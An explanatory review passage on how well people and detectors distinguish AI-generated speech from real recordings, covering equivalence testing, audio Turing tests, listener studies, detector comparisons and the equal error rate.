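Before collecting data for an equivalence test, the researcher fixes a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which assumes no difference, an equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin. The researcher may claim equality only if the data rule this out in both directions. Donald Schuirmann described the standard version, the two one-sided tests procedure, in 1987 for comparing how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream. Speech researchers have started to cite it, for example in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026). If each of the two tests allows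 a 5% chance of error, the researcher can claim equality when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

The calculation below uses the ElevenLabs result on Expresso as an example. Varadhan and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals between 4.04 and 4.45 points in size. The calculation assumes that these are half-widths, so each rate is accurate to about ±4.2 points, and that the samples of ratings are independent.

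difference = 69.85 − 70.68 = −0.83 points

standard error of each rate = 4.2 / 1.96 = 2.14 points

standard error of the difference = √(2.14² + 2.14²) = 3.03 points

90% interval = −0.83 ± 1.645 × 3.03, or about −5.8 to 4.2 points

The data therefore support equality within 6 points but not within 5. With a 6-point gap in the fooling rate, listeners would be right 53% of the time when half the clips are fake. That is close enough to guessing for many purposes, but the study did not set a margin in advance, and choosing 6 after seeing the interval is not a valid test of equality.

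This result assumes that the published figures are half-widths of the intervals and that the ratings are independent. If the figures were full widths, the data would support equality within 4 points. They seem more likely to be half-widths, because about 485 independent ratings per system would give half-widths of this size. The ratings are less likely to be independent. Each listener judged many clips, and many listeners probably judged the same clip, so the ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings would. The result also covers only two actors' voices.

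By the same reasoning, the Queen Mary clone experiment is more informative than its non-significant result suggests. Its data give a 90% interval for d′ with an upper limit of about 0.2, so listeners like those in the study could average at most about 54% correct on such clips.

Narrow margins need a lot of data. For an accuracy near 50%, the number of independent judgments needed for a 95% margin of ±2 percentage points is

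n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many judgments, about 9,600. These figures assume the judgments are independent, so 24 people judging the same 100 clips would not be enough.

### The Audio Turing Test

Other researchers have modelled their tests on Alan Turing's imitation game. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Turing Test*, designed one for Chinese speech because they considered MOS too unreliable. They point out that MOS ratings vary with listeners, equipment and mood, and that the best systems all score near the top of the scale.

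The test uses sentences that are difficult to read aloud. Some contain dates, English words or classical poetry, some call for laughter or emotion, and others include characters with more than one pronunciation. Listeners answer "human", "unclear" or "machine" and give a written reason. The answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and a system's score is their average.

For every ten clips, the researchers included two real recordings and one deliberately flawed fake as traps. They discarded a listener's batch of answers unless the listener correctly identified the flawed fake and at least one real recording. They also discarded answers that contradicted the listener's written reason. The traps catch only some careless listeners, since a person who picks "human" or "machine" at random has a 3 in 8 chance of passing them.

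The study had 857 listeners. ByteDance's Seed-TTS scored highest at 0.417, followed by MiniMax-Speech at 0.387, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 0.138. Scores also varied between voices from the same system, and Seed-TTS's voices ranged from 0.35 to 0.47. Listeners' main complaints were unnatural intonation and emotion that was flat or didn't fit the words. GPT-4o also had a foreign accent in Chinese, so its low score may not apply to its English.

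Wang and colleagues describe the best score as well below the level of real speech, but their main results table has no row for real speech. Scores on the traps aren't a fair substitute, because the researchers discarded batches in which listeners failed to recognise both real recordings. Even a perfect imitation wouldn't score 1, since listeners in the Human Fooling Rate study called only 71% to 78% of real recordings human. The score also doesn't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement, because a system would get 0.5 if every listener answered "unclear", or if half were sure it was human and half were sure it was a machine.

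### A language model as the judge

Because testing with listeners is slow and expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a model called Auto-ATT to judge speech. They built it by fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, on listeners' answers. Auto-ATT assigns a probability to each of the three answers and calculates a score between 0 and 1 from those probabilities.

Fish Audio (2026) used this judge to evaluate its text-to-speech system S2. The company reports a score of 0.483, or 0.515 after another language model added delivery instructions to the text, and claims a clear lead over Seed-TTS at 0.417. But the scores for Seed-TTS and the other companies' systems come from human listeners in the original study, so the table compares a model's ratings of S2 with human ratings of its competitors. The narrow confidence intervals don't account for any difference between the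 two kinds of judge.

A fair comparison would use the same judge for all the systems. The report does this only for Fish Audio's own systems, and S2 scored barely higher than its predecessor, S1 (0.483 versus 0.479). With the same judge, the added instructions made a larger difference than the change from S1 to S2.

Even then, it is unclear how well Auto-ATT's scores match human judgments. When Wang and colleagues had it rank the 20 voices in their study, it disagreed with the listeners on the order of 63 of the 190 possible pairs. This is a Kendall distance of 0.33, where a random ranking would average 0.5. The original Qwen2-Audio, without the extra training, disagreed with them on 66. Auto-ATT did much better at telling real recordings from deliberately flawed fakes, but that is easier than comparing good voices.

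A model like this can compare versions of a system cheaply and consistently, which can help developers decide which ones to test on people. As with any other judge, its results can prove a difference between fake and real speech but not the absence of one, and a score near 0.5 may only reflect the model's uncertainty.

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine general-purpose AI models, none trained for the task, could tell if the second speaker in a recorded conversation was human. The best model was right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for people. GPT-4o's audio model recognised 96% of the conversations between humans, but it also called all but one of 144 synthetic conversations human, so its verdict of "human" was nearly useless. A judge that the researchers trained for the task reached 96% accuracy.

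### From clips to conversation

The recordings came from a Turing test of nine systems that people can talk to, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers talked with the systems in a studio, in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. The researchers often gave a system a role, such as a friend back from a holiday, and told it not to reveal what it was. They then put the recordings into an online game, where 397 people made 2,968 judgments of these and other conversations.

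None of the nine systems reached the 50% pass mark set by Li and colleagues. In English, judges identified real people as human 87% of the time, but identified the best system, Kimi K1.5, as human only 31% of the time. In Chinese, the figures were 70% for people and 23% for the best system, GPT-4o. The pass mark is also too low to show parity, because judges who called 87% of the people and half the machines human would still be right about 68% of the time.

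The researchers had also made the task easier for the machines. They discarded conversations in which a system revealed its identity, evened out the pauses between turns, and removed many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not yet imitate. The judges might have found the machines even easier to recognise if they had been able to ask their own questions, as Turing's interrogator could.

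To find out what made the systems recognisable as machines, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate conversations on 18 features. The systems came close to people in logic, memory and pronunciation. They did worse in rhythm, intonation and emotion, and they tended to agree, apologise and thank people too much. However, three experts who knew which speakers were machines revised 29% of the ratings, so some of these differences may reflect what the experts expected to hear.

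Many of these weaknesses hardly show in a single sentence. Listeners can't tell from a clip of a fixed script that a system flatters everyone or answers a casual remark with a formal list. The researchers tested this partly by having two text-to-speech systems perform scripted conversations, some adapted from real ones. Judges called the second speaker human 26% to 38% of the time, more often than for most of the nine conversational systems, which had to invent their replies, but far less often than for people. Human-sounding words were therefore not enough to make the systems pass as human as often as people did.

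Parity on clips therefore may not carry over to dialogue, though the comparison is indirect because the study did not include PlayHT or ElevenLabs, the systems that matched real recordings on Expresso. The nine conversational systems date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, but confirming that would require another test of conversation.

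## How well listeners do, and how they compare with detectors

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is one of the largest studies of how well people recognise fake speech. It analysed 35,532 answers from 1,768 players of an online game, who heard fakes from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. An earlier round of the game, with 13 systems, provided the data for *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021). Between the two rounds, the share of fakes that players recognised hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but the share of real recordings they accepted as real fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in fake speech about as well as before, but have come to distrust real speech.

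### How the game works

A player hears one English clip at a time, can replay it as often as they like, and answers "real" or "fake". The website then shows the correct answer and a detector's answer. Players can stop whenever they want, and Müller and Choong excluded anyone who had played fewer than five rounds.

According to the paper, the software plays a real clip half the time. Otherwise it picks a speech system and then one of that system's fakes, favouring systems that have fooled many players so far. Each system's weight in the draw is

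weight = 1 − accuracy / (1 + ε)

where accuracy is the share of the system's fakes that players have recognised, and ε is a small constant (0.03 in 2021) that keeps every weight above zero. A system that players recognise 99% of the time has a weight of 0.04, and one that they recognise half the time has a weight of 0.51, so players hear the second about 13 times as often. This avoids wasting rounds on obvious robots. It also means that the 71.2% describes a deliberately difficult mix of fakes, and a plain average over the 138 systems would almost certainly be higher.

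The published percentages don't quite fit this description. Players were right on 71.2% of fakes and 64.1% of real clips, so their overall accuracy of 68.7% means about 65% of the clips they heard must have been fakes, not 50%. The discrepancy doesn't affect d′, which uses the two rates separately. It could affect how readily players answered "fake", because players who learn the answer after every round can notice that most clips are fake and adjust.

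Players had the most trouble with commercial systems, such as those from ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, and with systems that use a language model to predict speech tokens. The table shows five of the ten groups in the study. Players heard all the groups in the same game, so every d′ value uses the same false alarm rate of 35.9%.

| Source of the fakes | Fakes recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial systems | 61.3% | 0.65 |
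| Language models that predict speech tokens | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older sequence-to-sequence systems, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching systems, such as F5-TTS | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Attacks from ASVspoof 5 | 85.9% | 1.44 |

The commercial figure is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because only about 1,000 judgments seem to have been of commercial fakes. That count is inferred from the 8,929 judgments for commercial systems and language models combined, which had an average accuracy of 65.4%.

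Müller also works for Resemble AI, which has a stake in the finding that commercial voices are the hardest to recognise. But the finding is consistent with the Human Fooling Rate tests, in which two commercial systems fooled listeners far more often than the open-source ones did. Müller and Choong have also released the individual answers for others to check.

### Poorer hearing or less trust

Based on the rates in the two rounds, players' sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.21 in 2021 to about 0.92 in 2026. Their response bias (c) changed only from about 0.00 to −0.10, a slight lean towards "fake". Players therefore became worse at telling real speech from fake, which doesn't fit the conclusion that they hear the flaws as well as before.

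If they had simply become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes. With d′ still at 1.21, a false alarm rate of 35.9% would correspond to a hit rate of about 80%, but their hit rate fell slightly.

The two effects can be separated by calculating how accurate players with a d′ of 0.92 would be without a bias towards either answer. They would be right about 67.7% of the time on both real and fake clips. Lost sensitivity accounts for about 5 points of the 8.6-point drop on real clips, and the bias towards answering "fake" accounts for the other 3.6. On fake clips, lost sensitivity lowered accuracy by about 5 points but the bias raised it by 3.5, so accuracy looks stable.

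d′ measures only the distance between fakes and real clips, so it could fall because the fakes became more natural or because the real clips sounded more artificial. Both probably changed. The real clips in 2021 came from ASVspoof 2019, whose speakers were recorded in very clean conditions. In 2026 they came from ASVspoof 5, LJSpeech (one woman reading books aloud) and In-the-Wild (recordings of public figures). Listeners may take the noise or compression in such recordings as a sign of AI, even if they are no more distrustful than listeners were in 2021.

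Müller and Choong published only the players' combined accuracy on real speech, but the released data list the source of every clip, so anyone can calculate the accuracy for each collection. This breakdown would show whether one collection accounts for most of the false alarms. It wouldn't allow a like-for-like comparison with 2021, because the two rounds have no collection of real speech in common.

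Players in 2026 were also less practised. They averaged 20 rounds each, compared with 32 in the 2021 analysis, which included only people who had played at least 10. Players improve with feedback. In 2026 they were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, with little improvement beyond about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 people were left by round 50.

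Practice helped more in 2021 than in 2026. Müller and colleagues reported that accuracy in 2021 rose from 67% in the first 10 rounds to 80% afterwards, although 80% seems high given that Müller and Choong report an average of 72.8% for the same year's game. If those figures are right, beginners did equally well in both years, and accuracy diverged only with practice. Distrust that players brought to the game should have affected their answers from the first clip. It seems more likely that players could learn the flaws of the 13 systems used in 2021 but not those of the 138 used in 2026. Beginners in 2026 could still have raised more false alarms and missed fewer fakes at the same overall accuracy. This can be checked for 2026 because the released data include the number of each round a player completed.

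The lean towards "fake" is also uncommon in other recent tests. In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners correctly identified 67% of real clips and 61% of fakes. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, found 70% and 63%. Listeners in both studies leaned towards "real", which is evidence against a general collapse of trust in recorded speech. The game itself may encourage suspicion, perhaps through its feedback or its high share of fakes.

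Better fakes can also make people doubt real speech within a single study. In the Queen Mary experiments, listeners accepted the same real voices as real less often alongside clones than alongside generic AI voices. The difference was 19 points, about twice the drop between the two rounds of the game.

Nobody knows how the 2026 players compare with the 2021 players. Participation was anonymous and open to anyone, so the two groups may differ in more than the year they played, and some people may have played in both. The most direct test of growing distrust would be to play the 2021 clips to new listeners. If they called more of the real clips fake, and also caught more of the fakes, than the 2021 players did, Müller and Choong would be right.

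### Generators

Measured accuracy varies widely. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 meta-analysis that put it at 62% for fake speech, while individual results range from 16% to more than 80%. One reason is that researchers have tested different generators.

The often-quoted figure of 73% comes from tests of older speech systems. Mai and colleagues found that listeners caught 73% of fakes made with VITS, a text-to-speech system from 2021, which imitated one woman in English and another in Mandarin. *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) also reports 73%, but as the overall accuracy of 1,212 listeners on three public datasets from about 2021. Accuracy ranged from 65% on WaveFake, in which the real and fake clips all have the same woman's voice, to 81% on FakeAVCeleb, whose fakes all come from one early cloning tool. Because the datasets differ so much, their average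 is a poor guide to accuracy on any one of them, and a worse guide to accuracy on today's systems.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, which was also used to fake a call from President Biden to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. They played the clones and real recordings to 300 listeners, and about a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

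*Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) also used ElevenLabs. It tested 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese on 80 clips, half of them fake, from audiobooks and interviews in both languages. Listeners were right 59% of the time, and did better on the real clips. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) also found that people do better than chance on AI voices. These results fit the game's figures for commercial systems and suggest that people can usually do somewhat better than guessing on a good fake, though that advantage nearly vanished with the Queen Mary clones.

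Ivory and colleagues asked the same people to judge faces and voices, and found no evidence that people who were good at spotting AI faces were also good at spotting AI voices. Confidence was related to accuracy for faces but not for voices, so someone who feels sure about a voice may be no more likely to be right than someone who feels unsure. However, Gohsen and colleagues found a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy in one of their tests.

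### Clip length, script and language

Clip length has only a small effect on listeners' performance in the available data, although longer clips should give them more evidence. Mai and colleagues used clips of 2 to 11 seconds. When listeners heard one clip at a time, each extra second added 0.4 points to a score that combines accuracy with confidence, but this increase was not statistically significant.

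Barrington and colleagues used a wider range of clip lengths, from under a second to 53 seconds, and found that people did better on longer clips. People also did better on spontaneous speech than on scripted speech, but the spontaneous clips were usually longer, so the two effects are hard to separate. In a follow-up with 30 listeners and 25 new clips, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for spontaneous speech and 83% for clips that combined both. The difference was not significant, but the test was small.

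Listeners never misjudged six of the recordings in the main study. All six were real, and five were spontaneous speech, with "um"s, mouth clicks and background noise. Spontaneous speech may therefore help people recognise real voices more than it helps them catch fakes. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This is sensible advice, but the study didn't test it because listeners only heard recordings.

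Mai and colleagues found no significant difference between English speakers judging English and Mandarin speakers judging Mandarin. Everyone in that study was fluent in the language they heard, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for native speakers. San Segundo and colleagues tested listeners in both their own language and a foreign one, and found that they did better in their own. In the game, native English speakers had a slight advantage in 2021 and no significant one in 2026.

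Comparisons between native and non-native listeners need caution. In *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024) asked 85 people, mostly university students, to pick the fake from pairs of clips in Czech and Slovak, two closely related languages. Native Czech speakers did better than native Slovak speakers by 7 points in Czech and by 8 points in Slovak, so the two groups must have differed in something besides their native language.

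In the same study, listeners who used headphones were 92% accurate, and those who used loudspeakers were 81% accurate. Participants used their own devices, so the gap may partly reflect who owns or prefers headphones, but loudspeakers may also mask faint artifacts.

### Fakes inside real recordings

A forger can also replace a few words in a real recording. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 native English speakers to mark any parts that sounded artificial in 20 clips, each more than 10 seconds long. Five clips were real, five were entirely fake, and ten were real recordings with up to three fake passages. The researchers added quiet background sounds to every clip, then divided each into 0.2-second windows and checked which ones listeners had marked.

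| Type of clip | Fake windows marked | Real windows marked |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely real | – | 3.6% |
| Entirely fake | 8.3% | – |
| Partly fake | 29.3% | 11.4% |

Listeners marked 8.3% of the entirely fake clips, more than twice the rate for real clips. The d′ of about 0.4 indicates that they could hear some difference, and the c of about 1.6 that they were very reluctant to mark it. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% as below chance, but 50% is the wrong benchmark when leaving a clip unmarked counts as calling it real.

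Listeners did better on partly fake clips, with a d′ of about 0.7. This is probably because they could compare the fake passages with real speech in the same clip, as listeners could in Mai and colleagues' paired test.

Listeners also rated the entirely fake clips much lower than the real ones, by about 1.5 standard deviations, on qualities such as clarity and expressiveness. As in the Queen Mary study, people noticed a difference, but their decisions about what was fake hardly reflected it.

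Gohsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people recognised partly fake speech only 16% of the time. Listeners had to classify each clip as real, fake or partly fake, so the 84% they got wrong may include clips they found suspicious but labelled entirely fake.

### Distraction and training

Most listening tests ask people only to listen, whereas people on social media or at work have other things to attend to. Gohsen and colleagues cloned the voices of four newsreaders with TorToise, an open-source system, and played the clones and real recordings to 30 people in a laboratory. In one condition, participants also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Participants were right 66% of the time with this task and 68% without it.

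The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Based on the published averages, standard deviations and correlation, the true effect of the extra task could plausibly be anywhere from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 7. The extra task was also easy, and only 11 of the 30 participants found listening easier without it.

Accuracy rose to 75% when the clips accompanied news footage that didn't show the speaker. This surprising result comes from only eight clips per person. The video test also always came last, so practice may have helped, although participants received no feedback and did not improve significantly between the first two conditions.

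Practice without feedback generally seems to help little. Listeners in the studies by Mai and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues each judged 20 clips and did no better at the end than at the beginning. Mai and colleagues also played five labelled fakes to half of their participants before the test, which raised scores by less than 4 points on the measure that combines accuracy with confidence. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at telling those voices from real ones.

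Feedback helped players in the game, but they soon stopped improving. What they learned may also apply only to the systems they heard. Researchers could check this by training people on some generators and testing them on others, as they would in a careful test of a detector.

The comments that Warren and colleagues collected show that many listeners assumed a computer couldn't produce an accent or breathing, so they trusted fakes that had them. Training could correct this assumption, but rules about what fakes sound like go out of date, and teaching people to be suspicious of every artifact could simply increase false alarms.

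### Knowing the speaker

A clone has to sound human and also like a particular person. To test the likeness, Barrington and colleagues asked another 304 listeners to judge whether the same person was speaking in two clips with different words. The listeners didn't know that any of the voices were artificial.

| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
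| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

Most people therefore accepted a clone as the person it imitated. They could usually tell two similar speakers apart, so they weren't just answering "same" every time. For impersonation scams, this may matter more than how well people tell real speech from fake.

None of these listeners knew the speakers, and they had only a few seconds of real speech for comparison. Lavan and colleagues point out that a clone might be less convincing to someone who knows the original speaker well, such as a partner or close friend. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Gohsen and colleagues describe a study in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and classified it correctly only 37% of the time. However, knowing a professor from lectures differs from knowing a partner's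 voice, and recognising the voice could even make people trust the clone more.

San Segundo and colleagues used both familiar and unfamiliar voices, but they don't report in the abstract how familiarity affected accuracy. A better test would be to record pairs of relatives or friends, clone the voice of one person in each pair, and ask both the other person and strangers to judge the results.

### Listeners who don't expect a fake

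In every test so far in which people judged whether speech was real, they knew that some of it might be fake. Malinka and colleagues ran another experiment without this warning. They told 31 people that the experiment was a test of voice messages on WhatsApp, and played a game with them in Czech. Each participant received five messages, each with three statements about a country, and replied with the false one. Four messages were real recordings of the narrator. The fifth was a voice conversion that 12 experts had rated 3 out of 5 for quality on average.

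The researchers had asked participants to report anything unusual. Nobody reacted to the fake during the conversation, and one person asked to hear it again without becoming suspicious. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people said the sound quality had been worse, but only one participant (3%) mentioned anything that pointed to a deepfake. After the researchers revealed that at least one message was fake, 84% picked out the fake message and no others.

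So participants had heard enough to identify the fake, but this was of little use because most had not considered that it might be one. About a third said they hadn't considered it, explaining that they had concentrated on the game and weren't surprised by the poor quality.

The increase from 3% to 84% reflects an easier task as well as a warning. Before the reveal, participants had to suspect a fake without prompting. Afterwards, they could compare five messages and choose the one that sounded most different, which is easier than judging a single voicemail. The messages were also harmless. An unexpected request for money might have made people more careful, or its urgency might have distracted them further. The participants were 31 young acquaintances of the researchers, 42% of whom worked in IT, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance.

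General hints about trust had much less effect when people already knew what to listen for. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some participants that the clips came from a promising new technology and others that a malicious actor was targeting the platform. They also labelled a random half of the clips as coming from a verified source. Neither the story nor the label had a reliable effect on how much fake speech listeners marked, although a study of 47 people could easily miss a modest effect. All the participants had been told to look for artificial speech, so the result doesn't show that such labels are harmless in everyday life.

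### People and detectors on the same clips

The detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, 26 percentage points more than the players. It did worst on fakes from language models (83.7%) and from diffusion systems (84.7%), which produce speech by gradually removing noise. It was more than 99% accurate in four of the ten groups. These results show that most of the fakes still differed from real speech in ways a program could detect.

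These results don't show how the detector would compare with people on a new generator. Müller and Choong built the detector in-house and trained it on "a mix of public and internal data" that they don't describe further. Most of the fakes in the game come from public collections, one of which Müller helped to create. The detector may therefore have been trained on other clips from the same systems, or on some of the same clips.

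The paper calls the detector's performance stable because the corresponding figure for 2021 was 95.5%. But that figure came from a different detector tested on different clips, and a flaw in the data probably raised it considerably. In ASVspoof 2019, the amount of silence at the beginning and end of a clip helps reveal whether it is real. Müller and colleagues reported that a detector that could use this shortcut was right 95% of the time. After they trimmed the silence, a detector called RawNet2 did about as well as the players and struggled with many of the same fakes. Both the players and RawNet2 were right only 50% to 60% of the time on clips from two advanced text-to-speech systems.

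Warren and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three listeners on each clip with the average performance of four detectors. The table shows the results for 3,400 clips from ASVspoof 2021.

| Clips | Both right | Only listeners right | Only detectors right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 fake | 977 | 170 | 447 | 106 |
| 1,700 real | 1,077 | 375 | 140 | 108 |

Listeners were right 76% of the time and the detectors 78%. Listeners caught 67% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of the real clips, while the detectors caught 84% and wrongly flagged 28%. Warren and colleagues conclude that people tend to miss fakes and detectors tend to raise false alarms.

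The listeners and detectors made different mixes of errors mostly because their thresholds differed. The rates give a d′ of 1.51 for the listeners and 1.56 for the detectors, so they were about equally good at telling real from fake. The listeners leaned towards "real" (c = 0.30), while the detectors leaned towards "fake" (c = −0.21). With a different threshold, the detectors could have made about the same mix of errors as the listeners.

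However, a threshold can't explain why listeners and detectors were wrong about different clips. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 90 errors on fakes and 70 on real clips. They actually shared only somewhat more, 106 and 108. Listeners often caught fakes that sounded robotic or had poor sound quality but got past the detectors.

Combining the two could therefore help. If a clip counts as fake only when both call it fake, the hit rate is 57% and the false alarm rate is 6%, for a d′ of 1.7. If it counts as fake when either one does, the rates are 94% and 37%, for a d′ of 1.9. When half the clips are fake, neither rule improves accuracy by more than a percentage point. But at the same false alarm rate, each rule misses fewer fakes than either judge alone would with an adjusted threshold.

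Results on the other two datasets were mixed. The detectors did slightly better on WaveFake (74% against 70%), and the listeners did much better on FakeAVCeleb (86% against 74%). The detectors had the advantage of training on clips from the same datasets. Voting helped the listeners, who scored 76% as a group on ASVspoof 2021, compared with 71% for the average individual. The detector scores are averages across four detectors, so the best one may have scored higher.

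Pooling answers from more listeners helps further. Mai and colleagues averaged all listeners' confidence-weighted answers to each clip and measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| Individual listeners without examples | 74% |
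| Individual listeners who had heard examples | 76% |
| Pooled listeners without examples | 96% |
| Pooled listeners who had heard examples | 94% |
| Detectors trained on the same voices and generator | 100% |
| Detectors trained on other collections | 25% |

Pooling works because it averages out individual mistakes, such as a lapse of attention or an unusual threshold for calling a voice fake. It can't remove errors that nearly everyone makes, such as taking a flat but real voice for AI. The result also depends on individuals already being able to recognise the fakes fairly well. For clones like those in the Queen Mary study, a crowd would have a much weaker signal to pool. A newsroom could ask a panel to judge a leaked recording, but someone answering the phone has to decide alone.

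The 25% is worse than guessing, which means the detectors usually rated the real clips as more suspicious than the fakes. They had evidently learned differences that gave the wrong answer on unfamiliar speech.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and detectors should judge the same clips under the same conditions. In the game, the detector worked directly on the audio, while players heard it after browser compression and through whatever equipment they had. A panel of listeners should also be compared with a group of detectors, and a single listener with a single detector.

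Listeners and detectors should be compared on speech from generators that are new to both. The detector should be tested on systems released after its developers collected the training data, with unfamiliar speakers and recording conditions. Listeners should get no feedback on fakes from the systems in the test. Otherwise the comparison partly measures which side has had more practice.

Researchers should also fix the detector's threshold in advance, using other recordings. In the 2021 game, the software kept recalculating the threshold from clips that players had already heard, so the detector could adapt to the test. People effectively choose their own thresholds, so comparisons with them should include both hit rates and false alarm rates.

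Mai and colleagues came closest to these conditions when they compared listeners who had heard no examples with detectors trained on other collections. Both were tested on the same clips and compared by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The listeners did far better, scoring 74% against the detectors' 25%. But the detectors were of a type used as a baseline in 2021, and the fakes imitated only two women. Müller and Choong tested a stronger detector on far more systems, but didn't establish which of those systems were represented in its training data. So it's still unclear whether the best current detectors would beat people on a generator that is new to both.

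## The equal error rate and what it leaves out

Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate (EER) instead of its hit rate and false alarm rate. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misclassifies the same percentage of real recordings as of fakes. A detector with an EER of 1% can classify 99% of real recordings and 99% of fakes correctly if someone sets its threshold at that point.

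### Finding the EER by hand

Suppose a detector gives ten real recordings and ten fakes a score between 0 and 100, with higher scores for recordings that seem more likely to be real:

- Real recordings: 35, 48, 55, 62, 68, 74, 79, 85, 91, 96
- Fakes: 4, 9, 13, 18, 24, 29, 33, 41, 58, 71

The detector answers "real" if a recording's score is at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 30, it accepts all the real recordings, but also the four fakes that scored 33, 41, 58 and 71. The table shows the results at higher thresholds.

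| Threshold | False alarm rate | Missed-fake rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 34 | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 45 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 75 | 60% | 0% | 30% |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 50, so the EER is 20%. Any threshold above 48 and up to 55 gives the same result, because no recording scored between those two numbers.

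In a small set, the two rates may never be exactly equal. For this case, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, give the rule of averaging the two rates at the threshold where they are closest. Without the real recording that scored 48, for example, the rates would be closest just above 55. The detector would flag two of nine real recordings (22.2%) and miss two of ten fakes (20%), for an EER of 21.1%.

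The detector can have a lower overall error rate than its EER. With equal numbers of real and fake recordings, it gets 20% wrong at the EER threshold but 15% wrong at a threshold of 34 or 45.

### Why researchers adopted it

The equal error rate (EER) makes detectors easy to rank because it is a single number. Researchers don't have to justify a threshold or decide how much worse it is to miss a fake than to reject a real recording. They can also compare detectors that use different scales, such as 0 to 1 and −20 to 20. In *WeDefense*, a paper about a toolkit for building detectors, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) attribute the EER's long popularity to the fact that researchers don't have to choose a threshold.

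Unlike percent correct, the EER doesn't depend on the mix of real and fake recordings in the test. At the threshold of 50, the toy detector gets 20% of real recordings and 20% of fakes wrong, so it is wrong 20% of the time whether fakes make up 1% or 99% of the recordings. The best threshold for a particular mix does at least as well, so the detector's total error at that threshold is never higher than the EER. Kinnunen, Lee and Tak (2023), in *t-EER*, cite this property as a reason to use the EER to measure how well a detector separates two classes.

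There is also a simple link to sensitivity. If the scores of real and fake recordings follow two bell curves of equal width, the EER threshold is the same as that of an unbiased listener, who is right with probability Φ(d′/2). The EER is the share that remains:

EER = Φ(−d′/2)

van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, derive the same formula for systems that recognise people by voice. An EER of 20% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, and an EER of 1% to about 4.7. In the other direction, the d′ of 0.92 for players of the 2026 online game corresponds to an EER of about 32%.

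### The two omissions

Choosing 50 as the threshold for the toy set required knowing which recordings were fake. A bank has to set its threshold before the calls come in, and the calls aren't labeled as real or fake. The EER doesn't measure how far the bank's threshold will be from the ideal one.

Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) point out in *AUDDT* that some papers also calculate a detector's accuracy at each test set's EER threshold, which makes that accuracy too optimistic for the same reason. Their toolkit uses one threshold for all 31 of its collections of recordings. A fixed threshold also makes it possible to test a detector on real recordings alone, where the EER can't be calculated because there are no fakes. In one such test, a detector flagged as fake 82% of real recordings that speech-enhancement software had cleaned up.

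The EER also gives the two errors equal weight, so two detectors with the same EER can differ greatly in their value to a user who cares more about one error than the other. Suppose the two highest-scoring fakes in the toy set had scored 97 and 99 instead of 58 and 71. The EER would still be 20%, but a bank that wanted to let in at most one fake in ten would need a threshold above 97, which would reject every real customer. With the original scores, a threshold of 60 would meet the same limit and reject 30% of real customers.

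### Why rescaling the scores cannot change the EER

Someone could replace every score s with a new score g(s), where g is any rule that keeps the scores in the same order, such as adding 10 or doubling.

1. Take any threshold t on the old scores. A recording passes it if s is at least t.
2. Because g preserves order, s is at least t exactly when g(s) is at least g(t).
3. The threshold g(t) on the new scores therefore accepts exactly the same recordings as t did on the old ones, and gives the same false alarm rate and missed-fake rate.
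4. A threshold on the new scores can only split the recordings between one rank and the next. Some old threshold makes the same split, so rescaling adds no new pairs of error rates either.
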